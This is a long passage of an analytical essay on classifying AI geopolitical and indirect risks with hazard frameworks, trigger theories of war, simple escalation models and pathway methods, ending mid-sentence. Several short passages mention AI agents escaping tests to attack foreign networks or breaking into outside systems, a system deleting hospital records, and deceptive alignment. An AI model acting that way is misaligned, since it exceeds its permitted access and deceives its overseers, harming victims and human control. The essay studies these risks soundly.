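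STPA, which Chin recommends for non-linear risks, reverses the bow-tie convention by requiring hazards to be undesirable. This removes Chin's objection to the one hazard that seemed out of place. Chin's other hazards become hard to justify instead, because a model that can answer difficult questions about biology, for example, is doing what its developer built it to do.

The wording of that hazard would still need work. Leveson and Thomas warn against calling a hazard "unsafe", because the analyst is supposed to specify what makes the state unsafe, and "destabilized" has much the same problem. A more useful entry might be "the two powers' forces operate at close range without a working line of communication". An analyst can invert that entry to get a safety constraint, as Leveson and Thomas do with the distance between aircraft. The constraint would be that the powers must keep a working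 line of communication whenever their forces are that close. Inverting "destabilized geopolitical environment" gives only the constraint that the environment should be stable.

Whether the tension counts as a hazard also depends on the system under analysis. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applies STPA with an AI developer as the system. The losses Mylius lists are the company's own, such as stolen intellectual property, a damaged reputation and fines. Mylius notes that a full analysis might also cover losses to others, such as compromised national security.

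With that boundary, tension between countries is part of the environment rather than a state of the system, so it could be one of the worst-case conditions but not a hazard. The hazard would have to be a state of the company, perhaps that it cannot account for who has copies of its most capable model. In calm times this might lead only to an embarrassing investigation, but when tension is high, a rival government might conclude that the model was already in military use and act on that belief.

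A war could still appear on the company's list of losses. The *STPA Handbook*, in guidance reproduced by the Eclipse Foundation, allows losses to involve parts of the environment over which the designer or operator has little or no control. But the handbook states that hazards should refer to factors that the system's designers and operators can control or manage, and no AI company can manage relations between two states.

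If the system is the international order, the tension becomes a state of that system and can be a hazard. The loss is war, and the collision at sea is one of the worst-case conditions. But the international order has no designer, and nobody can reliably give orders to all its states. STPA can handle some of this, because Leveson and Thomas do not assume that anyone obeys a command, and they allow for several controllers giving conflicting ones. An analyst could treat the governments as joint operators that influence each other through treaties and hotlines. But if neither government accepts responsibility for a constraint, the analyst has no one to assign it to.

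### Hazards in climate science and disaster research

Climate scientists also needed a neutral word, and they chose "climatic impact-driver" rather than "hazard". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses the term for a physical condition of the climate that affects society or ecosystems. Ruane (2022), in *The Climatic Impact-Driver Framework for Assessment of Risk-Relevant Climate Information*, gives averages, events and extremes as examples, and says a driver can be "detrimental, beneficial, neutral, or a mixture of each". According to the IPCC's *AR6 WGI FAQ Chapter 12*, a driver is called a hazard only when experts determine that it is detrimental to a specific system. A mild winter, for example, might be a hazard for a ski resort but a benefit to people with high heating bills.

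In this vocabulary, a hazard is always bad for something, so the second premise of Chin's argument would be a reason to call the tension a hazard. The race would fit better as a driver, because it can bring money to chip makers and speed up medical research as well as damage relations between states.

In its guidance for authors, the IPCC (2020) similarly restricts "risk" to adverse consequences. It calls this "a definitional choice" and notes that fields such as finance treat risk as value-neutral. ISO 31000 also defines risk neutrally, but the safety standards mention only harm in their definition of a hazard.

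Disaster researchers work with hazards that nearly everyone would call bad. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing published by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) define a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. They started with a UN list of 302 hazards and surveyed experts about which could escalate into a global catastrophe. The ten ranked highest include deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, nuclear winter and international armed conflict. All 26 respondents who answered about armed conflict agreed that it could escalate, while 38 agreed and 39 disagreed that flash floods could.

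International conflict, which Chin classes as a consequence, is therefore a hazard for Stauffer and colleagues, who warn that it could lead to a nuclear exchange and then a nuclear winter. AI was not on the original list of 302 hazards. Respondents named it as a missing driver of risk, and the briefing treats it as a process that can create or amplify hazards. For example, AI-driven decisions may inadvertently escalate geopolitical tensions.

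Stauffer and colleagues also use the terms exposure, meaning people and assets in places where a hazard could affect them, and vulnerability, meaning conditions that make a community or system more susceptible to a hazard's impact. An analyst could call the collision at sea the hazard and the tension between the two states a vulnerability, because the same collision would do little damage to a friendly relationship. Chin's Cold War precedent, in which the rivalry made local wars larger, is also better read this way.

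Chin's short entries list only a hazard, an event and a consequence. Tension has to go under one of these, and "hazard" is the closest. If the entries also had a place for vulnerability, Chin might not have had to call tension a hazard.

### The capability, the race or the tension as the hazard

The definitions allow at least three choices of hazard in Chin's case. The hazard could be an AI capability with military value, the race between states, or the tension that the race causes. War is the final harm in each version, but the event, the safeguards and the people responsible differ.

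| Hazard | Event | Immediate consequence | Safeguards | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability with military value | A government learns that a rival may be ahead and speeds up its own program | A race between states | Leave out the capability, protect the model from theft, let outsiders test it | Developers and their regulators |
| Race between states | A dispute over AI leads the two governments to break off talks | High tension | Agreements on the pace of development, inspections to check compliance | Governments, with help from developers |
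| High tension | Almost any incident, such as a collision at sea | War | Hotlines, rules for encounters between forces, mediation | Foreign ministries and armed forces |

The first version is closest to how Chin treats the biological and cyber risks, and it gives developers something to test. But governments react to what they believe about a rival's models. A false report of a breakthrough could speed up the race as much as a real one, and a developer's test would show only what the model can do. Leaving out the capability would help only if rival governments believed the developer had left it out.

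If the hazard is the tension, the analysis is most useful to people trying to prevent a war. A hotline between two navies helps whether their governments are in dispute over AI, trade or an island. But AI has almost no role in this version, because the event and safeguards would be the same if AI had never existed. A developer who read only this row would find nothing in it that they could act on.

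The race is probably the best choice for an analysis of AI risk. It is the last stage in the chain at which decisions about AI still make much difference, and the governments responsible can influence both their AI programs and their relations with rivals. It also avoids Chin's difficulty, since a race to build a useful technology has benefits as well as dangers. The main drawback is that relations may decline without any single event as clear as the broken-off talks in the table. ISO's definition of an event includes a change in circumstances, but it is hard to date a change that takes several years, and even harder to interrupt it.

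### The same state in two chains

In the table, the consequence in each row is the hazard in the next. The same thing can be both because the two words describe roles in a chain. High tension is the consequence of the race and the hazard that may lead to war. Stauffer and colleagues extend the chain, with war as the hazard and nuclear winter as one possible consequence.

Two of Chin's own entries already overlap. Chin lists more international conflict among the consequences of a cyberattack. That conflict could easily destabilize relations between states, which is the hazard in the geopolitical entry. An analyst who treated the six risks as separate would miss this connection, although Chin does warn that real risks are interconnected.

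The UK Civil Aviation Authority recommends drawing several small, linked bow-tie diagrams when a single one would become too complicated. Here, one diagram could show how the race leads to tension, and another how tension leads to war. AI policymakers could work with the first and military crisis managers with the second.

Splitting the chain can lead to double counting. Suppose, for illustration, that the race has a 20% chance of causing severe tension, and that severe tension has a 5% chance of ending in war. The chance of war by this route is 5% of 20%, or 1%. If one team reported a 1% risk of war from the race and another reported a 1% risk of war from the tension it caused, adding the two figures would count the same war twice and give 2% instead of 1%.

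Analysts also have to decide whether the tension is itself a harm or only a step towards one. It is a consequence either way. Under the ISO safety definition it is not a harm, because tension alone does not injure anyone or damage property. Under Chin's broader definition, years of public fear and extra military spending could count as harms. The tension would then be worth reducing even if it were certain not to lead to war.

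### How bad a state has to be

There is always some tension between rival powers, so an analyst who calls tension a hazard has to say how much counts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on safety cases, raises a similar problem about a direct risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The paper's example is goal misspecification, in which developers give an AI system a goal that does not match what they want.

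Feakins and colleagues consider this flaw a well-established hazard, but they ask when it becomes a hazardous event, which ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines as an event that can cause harm. It might become one when it causes billions of dollars in damage, or when people could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths. They also ask whether the flaw is a hazard only if the system is superintelligent and deliberately scheming against its developers. Finally, they ask who should decide, which becomes a pressing question if a regulator has to evaluate the safety case.

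Some of this uncertainty comes from confusing the hazard, the event and the size of the consequence. A misspecified goal is a hazard from the start because it is a potential source of harm, however small that harm would be. The hazardous event is something that happens because of the flaw, such as the system deleting a hospital's records to free up storage. The amount of damage is a measure of the consequence. Developers can use a threshold in dollars or deaths to decide whether the flaw belongs in an analysis of catastrophes, but a flaw that meets the threshold is still a hazard, not an event.

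Feakins and colleagues themselves do not always separate hazards from events. In their worked example, the two "hazardous events" are CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Both are lasting properties of a model, and Chin lists CBRN capabilities as a hazard. Both papers use the ISO/IEC definition of a hazard, so the difference comes from how they apply it.

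The same separation only partly helps with tension between states. Even mild tension is a small hazard, and no particular level of tension turns it into an event. A government still needs to know when to act, and it can't wait until people have died. It would do better to base its threshold for acting on signs it can check beforehand, such as whether the other side still answers the hotline.

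## Triggering events when many incidents could start the harm

Chin's other difficulty with geopolitical risk is that the harm "could be triggered by any event". Chin explains that small, unexpected incidents can quickly grow into large ones, which makes it hard to predict what will turn tension into war.

This could mean any of three things:

- Nobody can predict the trigger.
- The trigger does not matter, because if one incident had not started the war, another would have.
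- The trigger need not involve AI.

Whether a trigger was predictable, whether the harm depended on it, and whether it involved AI are separate questions. Nobody in June 1914 could have predicted that a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo would bring an archduke within range of an armed assassin, yet some scholars think the First World War depended on it. If an AI agent's attack on another country's power grid started a war that a collision at sea would otherwise have started, the trigger would involve AI but make little difference to whether war broke out.

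They also have different consequences for prevention. A government that can't predict the trigger can still prepare for incidents in general. If the trigger doesn't matter, preventing any particular incident only postpones the war. If the trigger need not involve AI, developers can't remove the risk by making their systems safer.

### Predicting the trigger

As with geopolitical incidents, nobody can predict the details of a biological attack, such as who will carry it out, when, or with which pathogen. Chin's entry for that risk avoids the problem by naming a broad type of event, the release of a CBRN agent, which covers many different attacks. The geopolitical entry could have named "an armed clash between the two powers", which would cover a border skirmish, a stray missile, or a collision followed by gunfire.

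Almost any release of a deadly pathogen would be a disaster, whereas rival powers can have many clashes and near misses without going to war. Officials could therefore recognize a release as a triggering event at once, but they could identify the clash that started a war only after the war had begun.

Here too, the difficulty comes from the low chance that any one incident will escalate, not from the risk being second-order. First-order risks can have the same low chance of escalation. For example, in a workshop with traces of solvent in the air, thousands of sparks may go out harmlessly before one starts a fire, and nobody can tell in advance which one it will be.

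### Whether the trigger mattered in 1914

Scholars of war have argued for decades about whether triggers matter, and their usual test case is the First World War. On June 28, 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia with German backing, Russia mobilized to support Serbia, and within weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) brings together several sides of the argument.

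The historian F. H. Hinsley was among those who thought Europe was so tense that if the Sarajevo crisis had not led to a great war, another crisis soon would have. McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, took a similar view of Vietnam. In February 1965, after an attack on American barracks at Pleiku, he urged President Johnson to begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Bundy later acknowledged that he had thought of such attacks as streetcars, because if he missed one he could count on another.

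The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow disagrees. In Lebow's chapter, the assassination is a cause in its own right because it changed the situation in Vienna and Berlin in six ways:

- Austria-Hungary's leaders believed that they had to respond forcefully or invite further challenges.
- The murder shocked the Austrian and German emperors and made both more willing to act.
- It removed the most important opponent of war in Vienna, Franz Ferdinand himself.
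- It may have persuaded the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, to risk a war he had previously rejected.
- It let Bethmann-Hollweg present Germany as the innocent party, which won him the support of the Social Democrats.
- It allowed the Kaiser and the chancellor to move towards war in small steps while telling themselves that others were responsible.

Lebow takes a counterfactual from the historian Samuel Williamson in which the assassins kill Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, instead of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Vienna would then have lost a supporter of war and kept Franz Ferdinand, its most influential opponent of war. If Williamson is right, an attack in the same city on the same day might not have led to war, which counts against the view that almost any incident would have started it.

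Lebow also argues that the opportunity for war was short. Germany feared Russia's growing army, Austria-Hungary felt threatened by Serbia, and Russia was determined not to back down again after earlier humiliations. These pressures were all acute at the same time for only about two years. By 1917, Germany's plan to defeat France before turning on Russia would no longer have worked, and its generals might have had to adopt a defensive strategy. If no suitable trigger had occurred before then, the danger could have passed.

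Lebow contrasts this with a nuclear chain reaction. A large enough lump of uranium contains so many atoms that some are sure to decay and start the reaction. A handful of governments produce far fewer incidents, so nobody can be sure that a suitable one will occur in time.

In a reply to Lebow in the same collection, Levy accepts much of his analysis but thinks that German leaders would have found another pretext because they knew their military position was getting worse. William Thompson, also replying to Lebow there, compares tension to dry firewood. Someone still has to light a match, but if dry wood has caught fire more often than wet wood, researchers can learn something about fires without studying matches. Thompson's example is the war that Britain and Spain began in 1739, named after the severed ear that a Captain Jenkins brought to Parliament. Some British politicians already wanted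 a stronger position in the Caribbean, so it's easy to imagine another incident serving the same purpose.

Thompson concedes that some triggers matter more than others. An incident is more than a chance trigger if it overcomes opposition that would otherwise have kept a country out of a war, as the story of Jenkins' ear did. Thompson wants researchers to compare many cases, including those in which no war followed, to find out how much triggers matter.

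Lebow and Thompson are partly answering different questions. Lebow makes a strong case that war would not have begun in the summer of 1914 without the assassination. Thompson asks whether powers in a situation like that of 1914 go to war more often than others, and the answer could be yes even if this war depended on the assassination. An analyst estimating future risk has to start from Thompson's question, because nobody knows which incidents will happen.

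But triggers may not be interchangeable. Europe's powers got through crises in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912–13 without a general war. Levy thinks this was mainly because Germany then had less incentive for a preventive war, while Lebow attributes it to the pressures on the different governments not yet having coincided. One war is too little evidence to decide between these explanations, but the earlier crises do show that a tense relationship can survive several serious incidents.

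How much the trigger matters may depend on what leaders already want. Lebow distinguishes leaders who are looking for an excuse from leaders who change their minds because of an incident. Lebow gives Hitler in 1939 and Johnson in 1964 as examples of leaders who invented pretexts when their opponents did not provide them. The trigger hardly matters in such cases, but on Lebow's account it mattered a great deal in 1914.

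Either kind of war could follow from an AI race. A government might expect its rival's AI program to produce a lasting military lead and decide to attack while it still could, as Levy thinks Germany would have done. Preventing collisions at sea would then do little to prevent war, because the government would find another excuse. If both governments would rather avoid war, whether they fight could depend on what happens at sea and how each side interprets it.

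### Slow stresses and fast triggers

Research on "polycrises", in which several global crises make each other worse, has a similar division. *Understanding polycrisis* distinguishes long-term stresses, which may take decades to develop, from acute shocks that seem to arise instantly. In the usual model, stresses gradually weaken whatever keeps a system stable, until a trigger can push it into crisis. For example, banks spent years trading opaque securities based on overvalued housing before the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers triggered the 2008 financial crisis.

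In Chin's scenario, the race and the tension would be stresses, and the collision at sea would be a trigger. This distinction gives AI a clear role even when it has nothing to do with the collision. It also suggests that analysts should monitor stresses, which usually change slowly enough to follow, because triggers are mostly unpredictable.

Stresses and triggers are not always separate. Sometimes the trigger is only the last addition to the stress, as when a little more warming pushes part of the climate system past a threshold. A stress can also produce a trigger. For example, a warming climate brings wild animals and people into contact in new places, and a virus may pass between them.

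The trigger need not involve AI, but an AI race could produce triggers in much the same way. A company in a hurry might deploy an agent without testing it properly, and the agent might break into a foreign government's network. In the Hugging Face breach, an agent got into an outside organization's systems, though the victim was a company, not a state. Chin also mentions experts who warn that certain AI-related attacks could create conditions like those before the two world wars.

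### A simple model of the risk

A small amount of mathematics helps to separate the contributions of tension and triggers. Suppose that incidents capable of starting a war happen at an average rate of *r* per year, and that each has a probability *p* of escalating into one. Over *T* years, the expected number of escalations is *r* × *p* × *T*. If the incidents are independent and neither *r* nor *p* changes, the chance of at least one escalation is:

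risk = 1 − exp(−*rpT*)

The term exp(−*rpT*) is the chance that no incident escalates. In the model, tension raises *p*, because the same collision is more likely to lead to war when the two governments already expect the worst of each other.

The numbers in the following table are invented to show how the model works, and are not estimates for any real pair of countries.

| Situation | Incidents per year (*r*) | Chance that each escalates (*p*) | Risk of war over 10 years |
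|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 0.0005 | 2.0% |
| Tense | 4 | 0.005 | 18.1% |
| Tense, with a quarter of incidents prevented | 3 | 0.005 | 13.9% |
| Tense, with the chance of escalation halved | 4 | 0.0025 | 9.5% |

About 40 incidents happen per decade in both the calm and the tense situation, but the risk of war is about nine times higher in the tense one. Even in the tense situation, any single incident has only a 1 in 200 chance of starting a war, so an analyst could be nearly certain that the next incident will pass peacefully and still worry about the decade.

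Preventing half of the incidents would lower the risk to 9.5%, just as halving the chance of escalation does, because the risk depends only on the product of *r* and *p*. The last two rows therefore don't show that it is better to work on escalation, since one removes a quarter of the incidents and the other halves *p*. The argument for working on escalation is practical, because a good hotline can help after a collision, a border shooting, a cyberattack or an incident that nobody has thought of. Preventing collisions, shootings and cyberattacks takes separate work on ships, border posts and computer networks.

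Suppose one of the four incidents each year involves AI. If developers prevented every AI incident, the risk would fall from 18.1% to 13.9%. Most of the risk would remain, even if an AI race had caused the tension.

The model can also include the race. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, consider it conceivable that the coming decades will bring an "AI cold war dynamic" that makes physical conflict between states more likely. Suppose that without a race there is a 20% chance that the next decade will be tense, and with a race the chance is 50%:

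- Without the race, the risk of war is 0.2 × 18.1% + 0.8 × 2.0% = 5.2%.
- With the race, it is 0.5 × 18.1% + 0.5 × 2.0% = 10.1%.

The race nearly doubles the risk without adding any incidents. An analyst who counted only wars that began with an AI incident would miss all of this increase.

The governments could bring the risk back down in two ways. If they ended the race and the chance of a tense decade returned to 20%, the risk would be 5.2% again. If the race continued but they halved the chance of escalation in tense decades, the risk would be 5.7%. With these numbers, the two reductions are about the same, so the choice would depend on which was easier to achieve.

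The disagreement about 1914 also fits the model. In the table, *p* is an average over all incidents. It could be 0.005 because every incident has a 1 in 200 chance of starting a war, or because one incident in 40 has a 20% chance and the other 39 have none. The risk over ten years is 18.1% in both cases.

If all incidents are equally dangerous, stopping any one of them achieves almost nothing. But if only a rare type is dangerous, as Lebow's account of Sarajevo suggests, preventing that type would remove the risk, provided someone could recognize it beforehand. In 1914, that could have meant better protection for visiting royalty, which would have been cheap.

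The risk in the tense situation also depends on how long the tension lasts. It falls from 18.1% to 3.9% if the period is two years instead of ten. This supports Lebow's point that delay can be valuable, because a danger that people put off may go away. Hinsley's view would hold only if *p* were much higher, the tension lasted much longer, or both.

### Where the model fails

In the model, the number of incidents doesn't depend on tension, but tension also produces incidents. Rival navies patrol closer to each other when relations are bad, and intelligence services attempt riskier operations. If tension raised *p* to 0.005 and also doubled the number of incidents to eight a year, the ten-year risk would be 33.0%, compared with 18.1% in the table. Leaders who want a war can also create incidents, as Levy expected of Germany. In that case, preventing accidental incidents would reduce the risk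 much less than the formula suggests.

Incidents also change tension. Russia gave way in 1909 after Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, so the crisis ended without a war. But Lebow argues that the humiliation left Russia's leaders determined not to give way again, which made the crisis of 1914 more dangerous. An incident can also make later crises less dangerous. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their governments. With a constant *p*, the model can't represent either effect.

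The most serious problem is that nobody can measure *p* directly. Wars between great powers are so rare that a peaceful decade is only weak evidence of how dangerous it was. With the numbers in the table, the chance of a decade without war is 98% in the calm situation and 82% in the tense one. If someone initially thought the two situations were equally likely, then after ten peaceful years they should still put the chance of having been in the tense one at about 46%.

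Analysts therefore have to judge *p* from other evidence, such as how close earlier incidents came to escalating or whether commanders on each side can contact each other. The model's output is no more reliable than those judgments. The model is useful mainly for checking whether an argument about triggers is consistent and for seeing what a proposed measure would change.

### The US–China incident channel

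In September 2026, the United States and China announced two such measures, a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI. On September 25, the White House stated that the two countries had agreed to set up the channel for "SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day and called them "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

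The channel mainly guards against escalation. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate. American officials could call promptly to explain what had happened and what they were doing to stop it. The call might lower the chance that the incident led to a war, though it would not prevent the incident or end the rivalry. Chinese officials would still have to believe the explanation, which is harder when relations are already bad.

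An AI incident channel can have only a limited effect, because the trigger need not involve AI. In the invented example where one incident in four involves AI, halving the chance of escalation for those incidents alone would lower the risk from 18.1% to 16.1%. Halving it for every incident would lower the risk to 9.5%. Military hotlines would handle the collision at sea, so it would be a mistake to judge the AI channel by whether it prevents every war that an AI race could make more likely.

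In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China AI dialogue as a way to protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings between them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Fewer misunderstandings could reduce tension. Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, which could reduce the number of AI incidents. Neither aim requires the countries to stop racing. In the same speech, Bessent warned against illusions about their differences over AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

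In that November speech, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. Neither government appears to have announced by late November that it was operating. The dialogue had at least continued at a high level, and Bessent expected the two sides to advance it in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi Jinping met that month.

After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. Like the channel, human involvement would be a measure against escalation, because a commander who must approve a strike may notice that the system recommending it has made a mistake. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could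 come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments set clear limits.

Liao also said that concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war are still lacking. Such scenarios would help officials decide which incidents require a warning through the channel and how quickly it would have to arrive. The two governments could also rehearse a few of them, so that people have practice using the line before a real incident.

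## How pathway models handle indirect effects

The concrete scenarios that Liao asked for are pathway models, which analysts can build in several ways. In Chin's example of a second-order effect, AI puts large numbers of people out of work, they protest, and the country's political order breaks down. Chin uses the example only to explain the term and does not chart it, but it is a good test of each method.

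To model how AI could cause political collapse through unemployment, a modeler has to choose a start, some intermediate steps and an end. The start could be the AI system's capabilities, the decisions of thousands of firms to buy it, or the resulting unemployment. The end could be the fall of one government or years in which nobody can govern. Pathway modeling methods differ in which of these choices they allow.

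### One route on a flowchart

The closest flowchart in Chin's paper is the one for gradual loss of control, which also runs through job losses. An analyst could adapt it to the political case:

capable AI → firms replace staff → mass unemployment → protests → political breakdown

A flowchart is easy to draw because almost anything can go in a box, including states such as high unemployment and events such as protests. The analyst doesn't need dates or probabilities, and can draw an arrow from the protests back to unemployment. The flowchart also helps people look for safeguards, such as retraining before mass unemployment, or unemployment benefits between unemployment and the protests.

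The flowchart leaves out every other route. Mass unemployment might instead lead to a new tax on AI companies, emigration, or a peaceful change of government at the next election. An arrow also means only "could lead to", so a step that happens half the time looks the same as one that happens one time in a thousand.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree shows some of the missing routes. The analyst starts with one initiating event and keeps asking what could happen next, usually with a yes-or-no question about whether some safeguard works. For the unemployment case, it might look like this:

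1. Unemployment rises by ten percentage points within two years. (This is the initiating event.)
2. Do benefits reach most of the people who lost their jobs?
3. If not, do mass protests begin?
4. If they do, does the government offer concessions that end them?
5. If not, do the police and army still obey the government?

Each path through the questions has its own ending, such as recovery, an early election or breakdown. But the tree is not specific to AI, because a severe recession could start the same one. Starting the tree earlier, with the release of a capable model, would include AI. The first question would then be about how many people thousands of firms decide to replace over several years, which a "yes" or "no" can't answer well.

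A fault tree starts with the unwanted outcome, such as "the government can no longer enforce its laws", and works back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that are all necessary, and an OR gate joins alternatives. Mass protests *and* a disobedient army might both be necessary for a breakdown, while the protests could come from AI-driven unemployment *or* a rigged election *or* a jump in food prices. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the outcome.

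The OR gate is useful here because it shows AI alongside other possible causes of unrest. However, the tree does not represent degree or timing. The box for mass unemployment is either true or false, so 12% unemployment for a year and 30% for a decade may count as the same.

Two papers from December 2025, written mostly by the same researchers at the AI risk organization SaferAI, apply these techniques to AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues define a risk scenario as a chain of events from "a single hazard (or initiating event) to a concrete harm". They want it to include the starting conditions, the intermediate events in causal order, and the points where safeguards could fail. The political case fits the intermediate part of this definition better than the initiating event or the final harm. It has no single initiating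 event unless the analyst starts with unemployment, and "breakdown" becomes a concrete harm only after someone decides what counts as a breakdown.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes it easier to keep AI at the start of the pathway, because it describes a hazard as often being a model's capability, property or tendency. The hazard would then be the model's ability to do office work, as it might be for Chin, and mass unemployment would be one of the steps that follow.

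Touzet and colleagues give an example of an indirect political effect in which a hypothetical AI system allocates health care and welfare, and its opaque decisions make people lose trust and lead to civil unrest. The example illustrates preliminary hazard analysis, an early and deliberately broad review of what could go wrong, so it has no steps between the loss of trust and the unrest.

### Numbers for cyberattacks

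Murray and colleagues go further and calculate risk by multiplying three quantities: how often someone starts a sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to the end, and the harm if it does. For a cyberattack, the first is the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes in a year. The second is the probability that an attempt gets through every step of the attack, and the third is the harm in dollars.

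Modelers first estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how each figure in that estimate would change if attackers had a language model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the risk each time, which shows how uncertain the result is.

Cyber offense is the only area where Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth. One of their models predicts a substantial increase in double-extortion ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them. They expect the increase once language models score near the maximum on BountyBench, a security benchmark, and think attacks per attacker would rise enough for security companies to notice.

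They also tested whether an expert reviewer would catch bad estimates. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. In one case they cut the chance that an attacker could collect the victim's data from 90% to 25%, and the reviewer replied that this step wouldn't be much of an obstacle. The reviewer's comments on the other two also leaned towards the original figures. The test involved only one reviewer, but it suggests that someone who knows ransomware well can recognize an implausible number. It is harder to say who could do this for the chance that protests over AI bring down a government, because nobody has seen that happen.

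Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation because these risks, like cyberattacks, involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They do not claim that it works for diffuse risks, such as labor market disruption, that build up through cascading effects.

The political case has a sequence of steps but no attacker, and the harm is hard to express in dollars or deaths. Frequency is an even bigger problem, because criminals launch many attacks every year, whereas a country may automate most of its offices only once. An analyst could instead estimate the chance of a breakdown over, say, twenty years, but would have no equivalent of the past attacks that make the cyber estimates plausible.

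Estimating the risk without AI would still be worthwhile. Governments fall for many reasons, so the risk that AI adds is the total risk minus the risk without AI. The analyst would also have to allow for paths that are missing from the model. Murray and colleagues leave out this allowance for simplicity, but acknowledge that their models do not include every path. Leaving it out would be riskier for political breakdown, which can probably happen in more ways than anyone could list.

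### When several steps share a cause

Good estimates for every step can still give the wrong overall probability. Suppose three experts each judge one step for an average country. The first estimates a 30% chance that AI causes mass unemployment, the second a 20% chance that this leads to serious unrest, and the third a 10% chance that the unrest leads to political breakdown. Multiplying the three gives 0.6%.

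Now suppose a quarter of countries have weak institutions, which make both unrest and breakdown more likely. The figures below are invented, but their averages match those the experts gave.

| Step | Average country | Weak institutions (a quarter of countries) | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes mass unemployment | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unemployment leads to serious unrest | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
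| Unrest leads to political breakdown | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.033 |
| All three steps | 0.6% | 4.5% | 0.1% |

The true average risk is a quarter of 4.5% plus three quarters of 0.1%, or 1.2%. That is twice the experts' figure, although each expert was right about the average country.

The mistake is in the third estimate. Countries with weak institutions are only a quarter of the total, but they make up about 63% of the countries where unemployment leads to unrest. The chance of breakdown among these countries is 0.2, and 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 gives the correct 1.2%. The third expert should have considered the countries likely to have unrest, instead of an average country that happened to have it.

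Murray and colleagues rightly ask for each probability on the condition that the earlier steps have succeeded, but experts still have to work out for themselves what kind of country or attacker would have got through those steps. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow parts of a scenario may each imagine different circumstances, so that the combined result matches no coherent real situation. Splitting a chain into more steps makes each step easier to judge but gives experts more chances to imagine different circumstances.

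A causal network represents the shared cause directly. Both papers recommend a type called a Bayesian network, which has a box for each event or state, arrows for direct influences, and a probability for each box given the boxes that point to it. Here, the analyst would add a box for the strength of institutions, with arrows to unrest and to breakdown. Murray and colleagues suggest the same solution for an attacker's skill, which affects several steps of an attack. If nobody can identify the shared cause, Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas, functions that describe how strongly outcomes go together without changing the probability of each one.

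The network also shows where the risk is concentrated, which the average does not. In the invented example, countries with weak institutions account for about 94% of the risk, so strengthening courts and welfare systems there would reduce it far more than doing so elsewhere.

A single cause can also affect many countries at once. Among 100 countries like those in the table, the expected number of breakdowns is 1.2. If AI spreads so evenly that mass unemployment strikes all of them or none, there is a 70% chance that it causes no breakdowns and a 30% chance that it strikes every country and causes four breakdowns on average. The expected number is still 1.2, but four governments collapsing at about the same time could be much worse than four separate collapses, because each country would have fewer stable neighbors to help it. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling extreme outcomes separately,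 because their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few rare outcomes cause most of the harm.

### Why feedback needs time steps

A Bayesian network can't contain a loop. If unrest causes more people to lose their jobs, the analyst would want an arrow from unrest back to unemployment. But then the probability of unemployment would depend on unrest, which already depends on unemployment, so the calculation would have no starting point.

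Modelers usually remove a feedback loop by giving each year its own set of boxes. Unemployment in 2030 affects unrest in 2030, which affects unemployment in 2031. No arrow points back in time, so there is no loop, but a ten-year model needs about ten times as many boxes. That adds a lot of work, since Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from experts for a single cyber model. Their network covers one year and has no time steps, which is reasonable for ransomware.

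System-dynamics models are designed to represent feedback. The analyst enters the starting level of each quantity, such as the number of people out of work, and equations for what raises or lowers it. A computer then updates the quantities at each time step. The causal loops that Bornes and colleagues drew for the clothing platform could be a first draft of such a model, without the equations.

A small invented example shows why the time steps matter. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to unemployment every year, and a quarter of the people already out of work because of AI or unrest find new jobs each year. Unrest also destroys jobs, in proportion to the unemployment that already exists. If *u* is the extra unemployment in percentage points and *f* is the strength of the feedback, then:

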